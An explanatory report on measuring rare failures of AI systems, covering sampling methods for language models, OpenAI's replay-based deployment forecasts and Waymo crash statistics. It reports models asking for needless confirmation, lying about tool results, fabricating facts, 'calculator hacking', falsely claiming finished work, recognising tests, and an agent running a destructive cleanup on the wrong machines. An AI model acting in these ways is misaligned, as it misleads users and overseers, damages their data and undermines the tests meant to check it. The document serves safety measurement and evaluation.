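In practice the steps are not fully independent, because altered copies resemble the samples they came from. If all the samples that survive an early step are moving toward the same kind of failure, later steps may never produce the other kinds.

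Many failures also lack a natural score like reply length, because they either happen or don't, as when an agent deletes a folder. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it will end in failure. Before the model has written anything, that probability is the failure rate the researchers were trying to find.

### Random text and small models

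Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, extended earlier work on this problem from image classifiers to language models. They chose a setting simple enough to check, using small models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when given random strings of tokens, such as jumbled English words or fragments of Python code. Each model always output its most likely token, so all the randomness was in the input.

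For each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model.

Two of their methods used importance sampling and favoured input tokens that pushed the model towards the target. Another divided the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) into two parts and combined the first part from each input with the second part from every other, without searching for an input that produced the target. This can turn 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

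Importance sampling did best, and the recombination method came second. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like recombination because importance sampling works only if the search finds some failures. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but we can calculate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

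The accuracy score is *p*/*e* − ln(*p*/*e*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *e* is the estimate, and lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more is reasonable for safety work, since underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it, but it affects which method ranks best.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried multilevel splitting on the same models and targets. They applied it to the activations, which can change by small amounts, because replacing even one word may change a text completely. They ranked samples by how far the target token lagged behind the model's top choice. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on two of the models and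 roughly tied on the third. The recombination method won under Wu and Hilton's score because it tends to overestimate.

All the methods made large errors. The standard deviation of the errors across targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no successful input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Splitting seldom returned zero, but it can reach activations that no actual text would produce.

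Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest outputs. A target with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which Parulekar and Liu estimate gives a relative error of about 48%.

### One question asked many times

Language models in ordinary use choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. The failure rate over all queries is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often people send each query:

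overall rate = Σ (share of queries that are *c*) × (elicitation probability of *c*)

Different models can have the same overall failure rate. In one, every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. In another, one query in 100,000 might have a 10% chance and the rest none. Someone who sends the second model its dangerous query ten times has a 65% chance of seeing a failure, while someone who sends the first model any ten queries has a one-in-100,000 chance.

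Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated elicitation probabilities for 313 harmful questions on five openly available models. They first showed that a single answer to each question reveals little. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

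They then sampled from versions of the models that they had altered to be less safe, and used the weights to recover the original models' rates. They report matching the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, which at the upper end meant 500 instead of 10,000. The method also worked for two unwanted behaviours on harmless questions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up. The savings were larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

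The 5% figure applies only to rates that the comparison could check. With 10,000 answers, the lowest rate above zero that plain sampling can show is one in 10,000. Even then, a single harmful answer is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. Angell and colleagues also left out questions for which plain sampling had found no harmful answer. For Phi-4, that would exclude nearly three-quarters of the questions, including those with the rarest failures.

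Their method also produced much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Nobody could confirm that number by plain sampling, and an altered model that missed the most likely route to a harmful answer could produce a similarly low estimate.

Rewording a question could greatly change its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, none meant to get around the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the topic as a whole. They also used the rates for some of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the others, with a statistical method for extrapolating extreme values.

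In *Rare event analysis of large language models* (February 2026), Dorman and colleagues proposed a more general framework that repeatedly makes small changes to a complete output and favours those that raise a chosen score. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple children's stories. Yang and colleagues note that the reference values came from plain sampling, so the results for the rarest outputs had no independent confirmation.

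Yang and colleagues also tested the framework on their own events. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 38% more computing than their own method used. Because they developed a rival method, an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

Their study has the best reference values of these. They estimated the probabilities of 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, two models far smaller than current commercial ones. Most of the events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens of a story. They added up the probability that the model gave the token at each position until it first appeared, so every sample contributed some information even if the token never appeared. The relative error of the reference values was about 1% for the rarest of these events.

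For each event, the researchers trained a copy of the model to produce it often, penalizing the copy for straying too far from the original. After training, they needed only 128 samples per estimate. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of 15 of the truth, which is crude but enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one. For 50-token outputs with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, while plain sampling would have needed 92 million.

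Training the altered copy takes about 38,000 samples per event. The method still used several hundred times less computing than plain sampling for the rarest single-token events. For combinations of three tokens, which were less rare, plain sampling used less computing in six cases out of ten. A developer would therefore have little reason to use the method for failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

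### Commercial models from the outside

Angell's and Yang's methods require access to a model's inner workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies multilevel splitting using only prompts and replies. The researchers generated prompts by converting random numbers into 40-token strings from a separate small model's vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers give similar prompts, so they can explore variations on any prompt that gets past a level.

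They measured two failures that waste computing, excessively long replies and endless repetition, on ten openly available models. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they measured only length. For Sonnet at a high reasoning setting, they used length thresholds of 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the samples passed the first threshold, a tenth of those passed the second, and a tenth of those passed the third. About a third of the samples that passed the third threshold also passed the fourth. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000, that a reply passes 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 replies.

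If the steps were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and plain sampling would have needed about 100,000 replies to reach the same error. The real error is probably larger. The commercial models' outputs were also partly random, so a prompt that passed a level once might not pass it again.

Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with plain sampling in four cases, and the average over five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer failures, and their lowest estimate was about 2 in 10,000. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the failure was common enough that they didn't need splitting. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts they tried.

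When Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, the estimate for the same model and failure changed by a factor of up to about 60. They describe their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence", which is sensible because few users send random strings of tokens. Readers can still use the figures to compare how well two models handle the same strange inputs.

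### From an estimate to a rate in real use

Calculating a failure rate for users from elicitation probabilities requires knowing how often people send each query. Suppose that harmful questions like those of Angell and colleagues have an average elicitation probability of one in 1,000. With that same test result, these questions would cause one failure in every 10 million queries if they made up one query in 10,000, but one in every 100,000 if they made up one in 100.

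Importance sampling cannot easily correct for unrealistic queries. It works on outputs because the model supplies the probability of everything it writes, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a particular sentence. Wu and Hilton suggest generating the inputs with a second language model, which would supply those probabilities, though the estimate would then depend on how well that model imitated real users. Williams and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying real conversations, but they counted failures directly, so their estimates were less precise for the rarest ones.

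In importance sampling, even a few grader errors can greatly distort the estimate. In the earlier example, each harmful answer from the altered model had a weight of 1/100,000. A harmless answer has a weight of about 1.1, because the altered model gives harmless answers slightly less often than the original. If the grader wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate rises from one in a million to about one in 900. Researchers can guard against this by checking the few failures with the largest weights by hand. Harmful answers that the grader misses are harder to catch, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that a grader does not recognise.

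Long tasks are probably the hardest case for importance sampling. An output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the original and altered models compound. If the original model gives each token of a failing output a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is about 11 after 50 tokens and more than 10²¹ after 1,000. A single such output could outweigh all the other results combined. Yang and colleagues kept their errors fairly stable up to 50 tokens, the longest outputs they tested, but a coding agent may write thousands of tokens before it deletes anything.

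An agent's failures also depend on what users and tools send back during the task. These replies do not affect the weights as long as they follow the same rules whichever model is running, but researchers still have to supply them. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user in multi-turn conversations but leave testing this to future work. For file deletion, researchers would also need realistic folders and commands, varied enough to include the circumstances in which agents fail.

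## Replaying real conversations before release

In deployment simulation, a developer has an unreleased model answer realistic queries from last month's conversations with users and counts how often its replies go wrong. The developer uses this count to forecast the failure rate in ordinary use, and can check the forecast after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. They then finalise the grader's instructions for each behaviour and use the share of replies that show it as their forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations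 with the new model.

A replay produces only one new reply in each conversation, and no user responds to it. Early experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but the missing response probably makes some failures harder to spot. Sheahan (2026) found in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one of them, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro and got code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained, and a replay would stop before the complaint.

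The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other kinds of misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. They left out business accounts, coding-agent sessions and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to ordinary ChatGPT use and not to incidents such as deleted home folders.

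The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which were not made entirely before release.

Some behaviours never appeared in a sample, and with a rate of zero, the researchers could not calculate the factor by which a forecast was wrong. They therefore calculate each rate as (*K* + 1/2)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of cases and *N* the number of replies. No cases in 200,000 replies gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. A hundred cases gives 50.25 instead of 50, so the adjustment matters only for the rarest behaviours. Readers can learn little about the true rate from the 0.25, which is a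 convention. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per 100,000.

### Direction and rate

OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, is made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine of the disallowed-content behaviours. When the real rate of one of these behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

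Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content, where the test had found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation would have been right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. A developer also could not have known before release which rates would change by a factor of 1.5, and therefore which forecasts deserved 92% confidence. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

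Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for three models. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 6.7 or 15. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but so can simply assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one.

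For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat that assumption overall. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. These six, from the results of Williams and colleagues, show how much its accuracy varied:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
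| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. These two results nearly cancel out in the researchers' scoring, and the simulation's overall deficit about equals its loss on calculator hacking. Eight of the eleven forecasts for disallowed content were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety forecast.

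Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation was closer than last month's rate for only three of them. It was closer for eight of the other 11, which changed more. A developer who wants warning of new problems would still need the simulation, because last month's rate can't be used to predict problems that haven't appeared yet.

The simulation was also more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviours. An average advantage that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the researchers corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they warn against treating this result as confirmation. The forecasts they filed before release, in March, had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

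### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In 100 million replies, OpenAI would have expected 1,700 cases, but the real number was about 35,200. Assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

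The same method could discover this behaviour and still badly underestimate it because an audit only needs enough examples for the pattern to stand out. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, and the researchers ran the audit when they already knew about it. They regard the result as limited evidence that an audit would catch other new behaviours, especially less common ones.

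To find out where the forecasts went wrong, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Users' requests are then the same in the simulation and in real use, so any difference in rates comes from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations shows the effect of changes in what users asked. The two errors multiply:

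forecast/observed = (rate on old conversations/rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations/observed)

The first factor is the conversation mismatch, and the second is the environment mismatch. If one is too high and the other too low, they can cancel out, so a forecast may be accurate by luck. If the replay environment had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment mismatch must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

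The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a mismatch they have since fixed. That would be good news, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations for the GPT-5.6 system card, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. Several of the errors for other misbehaviour were still too large to be noise.

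The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. The behaviour may have disappeared, but the simulation of GPT-5.4 missed about 95% of that model's calculator hacking, so real conversations with Sol would be more convincing evidence.

Using more recent conversations may also reduce the conversation mismatch. Misbehaviour rates drifted while a single model was in service, and for the median behaviour they varied more within a deployment than between deployments. OpenAI changed its instructions to the models during those periods, which may explain some of the drift. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones might have been better.

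### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will understate how often it fails in real use. In 2025, OpenAI reported that new training had cut its o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. The company cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results.

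Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". It also classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It often misclassified the real ones because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

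The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

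These averages could hide a problem in the most dangerous conversations. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter noted that models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed. This seems to happen in real use as well as in simulation. An agent may also be more likely to do damage in these situations, so the few conversations in which a model suspects a test may include a large share of the dangerous ones.

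Evaluation awareness has become a bigger concern with newer models. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests less useful. Replays should be less affected, since nearly all their text comes from real use. But in the comparison above, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, and a newer model replaying an older model's conversations might notice that it did not write the earlier replies.

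### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent's next step depends on what its last command returned, so replaying its work requires realistic simulation of both the user and the computer. Developers can rarely reconstruct every file, service and network connection as it was. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the damage that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

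Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, past tool responses from other sessions, and read-only versions of network services. It could also actually run some commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

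To test realism, another model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what random guessing would give.

Even if one judge can't tell a simulation from real use, the simulation may not be accurate, because a better judge might find differences. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had Sol judge a simulation of Sol's own work, and Sol picked the simulated version 42% of the time. Comparing the simulation's failure rates with known ones is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use, allowing for sampling error.

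These replays come closer than the ChatGPT study to forecasting file deletion. OpenAI grades misbehaviour in them by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The later simulation suggested that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others.

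The agreement is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on old data. Level 3 also groups deletions with other actions, such as uploading sensitive data. OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety for outside users, who have different tasks and habits.

The grader may also underrate severe failures of an unfamiliar kind. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested its grader on 21 real transcripts that people had rated level 3, and it recognised the severity 97.6% of the time. The researchers then removed the relevant category from the grader's instructions to simulate a failure that nobody had listed. The grader still rated 95% of severe cases level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at level 3 or above, so they could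 easily miss a severe failure of a new kind.

### What outsiders can check

Most researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

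That is surprisingly good for chats that are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat even triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. It was less useful for ranking models. The WildChat estimates were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for random guessing.

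An outside group could use this method to catch a badly wrong claim but not a slightly wrong one. Suppose a developer reports a harassment rate of 10 per 100,000 and the group's replay gives 24. A gap of that size is normal for WildChat, so it would not show that the claim was false. A result of 300 would be much harder to reconcile with the claim, since 95% of the estimates in the larger comparison by Sheahan and Carroll fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

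WildChat would be little help in checking claims about agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the other behaviours.

Outsiders also usually lack access to a model's chain of thought, which helps graders recognise deception. In the main study, hiding it raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The increase is larger for some behaviours; Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

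Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour replies from OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check does not remove the concern.

### Failures that old conversations do not contain

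The simulation is least informative about the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI did not expect these experiments to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. This could reduce the number of replays needed, but it requires conversations in which the failure can occur, and old logs may not contain any.

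Replaying old conversations can miss failures that involve new tools. Suppose a new model can send emails for its users and sends one to the wrong person once in every 1,000 uses. If 2% of replies use the tool, the failure rate is 2 per 100,000 replies. A replay of conversations from before the tool existed would give a rate of zero for this failure, however many conversations the developer replayed. Even without new tools, people may give a more capable model longer tasks and check its work less carefully.

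The tests so far covered successive models in one series, which people used in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Developers could test a new tool separately and estimate how often people will use it, but the forecast would then depend partly on a guess about users.

### Checking the developer's forecasts

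OpenAI invented the method, ran it on its own models, wrote the graders and holds the logs used to check the forecasts. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, although they can check the arithmetic. OpenAI's researchers did limit their own freedom by registering their forecasts and scoring rules. They also disclosed that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a mistake that had made their method look better.

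The forecasts in system cards have been harder to verify. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible. OpenAI says it will prioritize making such comparisons possible in future.

The July forecast for Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, but harassment did not differ significantly between Sol and GPT-5.5 in the simulation. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 therefore probably comes from changes in measurement. A reader who compared the two system cards could easily conclude that the new model was about one-sixth as abusive.

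A forecast may match the failure rate measured after release and still be wrong about the real rate, because the same graders label the replies before and after release. If a grader misses the same share of cases both times, the forecast will still appear correct. To check for this, people need to read a sample of the replies that the grader passed as harmless. For behaviours such as fabricating facts, they would also need the chain of thought, because the definition depends on what the model wrote there. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so that evidence may be getting weaker.

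## Crash records of driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are one of the few AI systems for which outsiders can calculate a rate of rare failures. The company, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage, and a federal order requires it to report crashes. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places. An earlier release, published in June 2026 and covering just over 220 million miles, put the reduction at 94% (Waymo, 2026).

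The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before, but Waymo's reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Most of the crashes are minor, and in 82 of the 186 reported in the county so far in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

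### How the comparison works

The crash counts come from reports that companies file under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies have to report even crashes with very little damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom tell the police about such minor collisions, so comparing total crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. The company therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone, set off an airbag, or cause a serious or fatal injury, though its data downloads also include comparisons for minor crashes.

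Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They calculate the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The benchmark varies widely by location. In the current data, it is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

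The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, they have one crash in 200 miles. A Waymo that covers 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car has one crash in 100 miles, because the other car's mileage isn't in Waymo's total. Counting crashes would make Waymo seem twice as dangerous, even though every car crashed once in 100 miles. Counting vehicles gives both groups the same rate.

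The benchmark for injury crashes also corrects for crashes that human drivers never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. On that estimate, the police hear about only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so the correction raises the recorded rate by 47%. With the correction, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 696, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not apply this correction to crashes that caused serious injuries or to crashes in which an airbag deployed.

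The 95% confidence intervals reflect chance variation in the number of crashes. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so almost all of this uncertainty comes from Waymo's much smaller count. The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark, such as a national correction for unreported crashes that doesn't fit San Francisco.

Kusano and colleagues found significantly fewer crashes for all three outcomes. Crashes between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction, and those that caused an injury were 96% less common than for human drivers (interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

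### Working back to three crashes

The figures used to calculate the 95% reduction imply that Waymo had about three serious crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.8%, which Waymo says amounts to 55 fewer crashes, so human drivers would have had about 58 (55/0.948). The city figures imply that two of Waymo's crashes were in the San Francisco area and one was in Phoenix.

The two earlier releases give the same number. In March 2026, Waymo reported a 92% reduction over more than 170 million miles. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page gave this reduction as 35 fewer crashes.

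| Data through | Driverless miles | Reported reduction in serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | Implied number for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | over 170 million | 92% (35 fewer) | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% (47 fewer) | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% (55 fewer) | 58 | 3 |

The reduction rose from 92% to 95% because Waymo's cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to the three crashes in their first 170 million. This does not necessarily mean the cars became safer. At the earlier rate, they would have had a 17% chance of driving another 100 million miles without such a crash.

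Three crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Waymo's cars would have had a 2.5% chance of three or more serious crashes over this distance if their underlying average were 0.6, and a 2.5% chance of three or fewer if it were 8.8. These two averages are the ends of the 95% interval. Compared with the expected 58 crashes, they give a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The next table shows how one or two more crashes over the same mileage would change the result.

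| Serious crashes in 271 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | Reduction from the human benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 93% | 82% to 98% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 91% | 80% to 97% |

Waymo's estimated rate of serious crashes is based on only three crashes. Two more would raise the rate by two-thirds but shrink the estimated reduction relative to the benchmark by only about four percentage points. A few more crashes would therefore not change the conclusion that Waymo has far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. Waymo would need more than 40 before chance became a plausible explanation for the gap. The rate itself is still uncertain by a factor of about 14, so it is a poor basis for comparing Waymo with another careful company.

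Further cases may already have happened. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* (2026) describes a July crash in Los Angeles in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Wong's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (2026) reports a November crash that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries. The method counts vehicles, so the Phoenix crash could add two to the total if both Waymos made contact. Police were still investigating the cause, but Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of who is at fault.

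The strength of the evidence varies by city. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 67 million miles through June, while human drivers would have had about 11. At the human crash rate, the chance of having none would be only about one in 60,000. In Atlanta, Waymo noted in June that its cars had had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles, compared with 1.2 expected for human drivers. Human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time, so Atlanta's record provides almost no evidence about the rate of serious crashes. Waymo claimed statistical significance there only for airbag and injury crashes, which are more common.

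### Why deaths remain uncertain

At the national rate given by Kalra and Paddock, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles and 3.0 in 271 million. Even if no Waymo had ever been in a fatal crash, the company's 220 million miles through March could not have shown a lower death rate at 95% confidence, because a fleet with the national rate would have had a 9% chance of no deaths over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles.

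The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, and in none did the Waymo appear to be at fault. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. An oncoming car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to the federal crash report cited in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

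The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police told CBS News that an SUV had apparently hit a man in the road and knocked him into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo collided (*Man dies after being hit by car*). Waymo said its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph. Waymo's comparison does not include this crash, which happened outside the five areas it covers and after the June cut-off.

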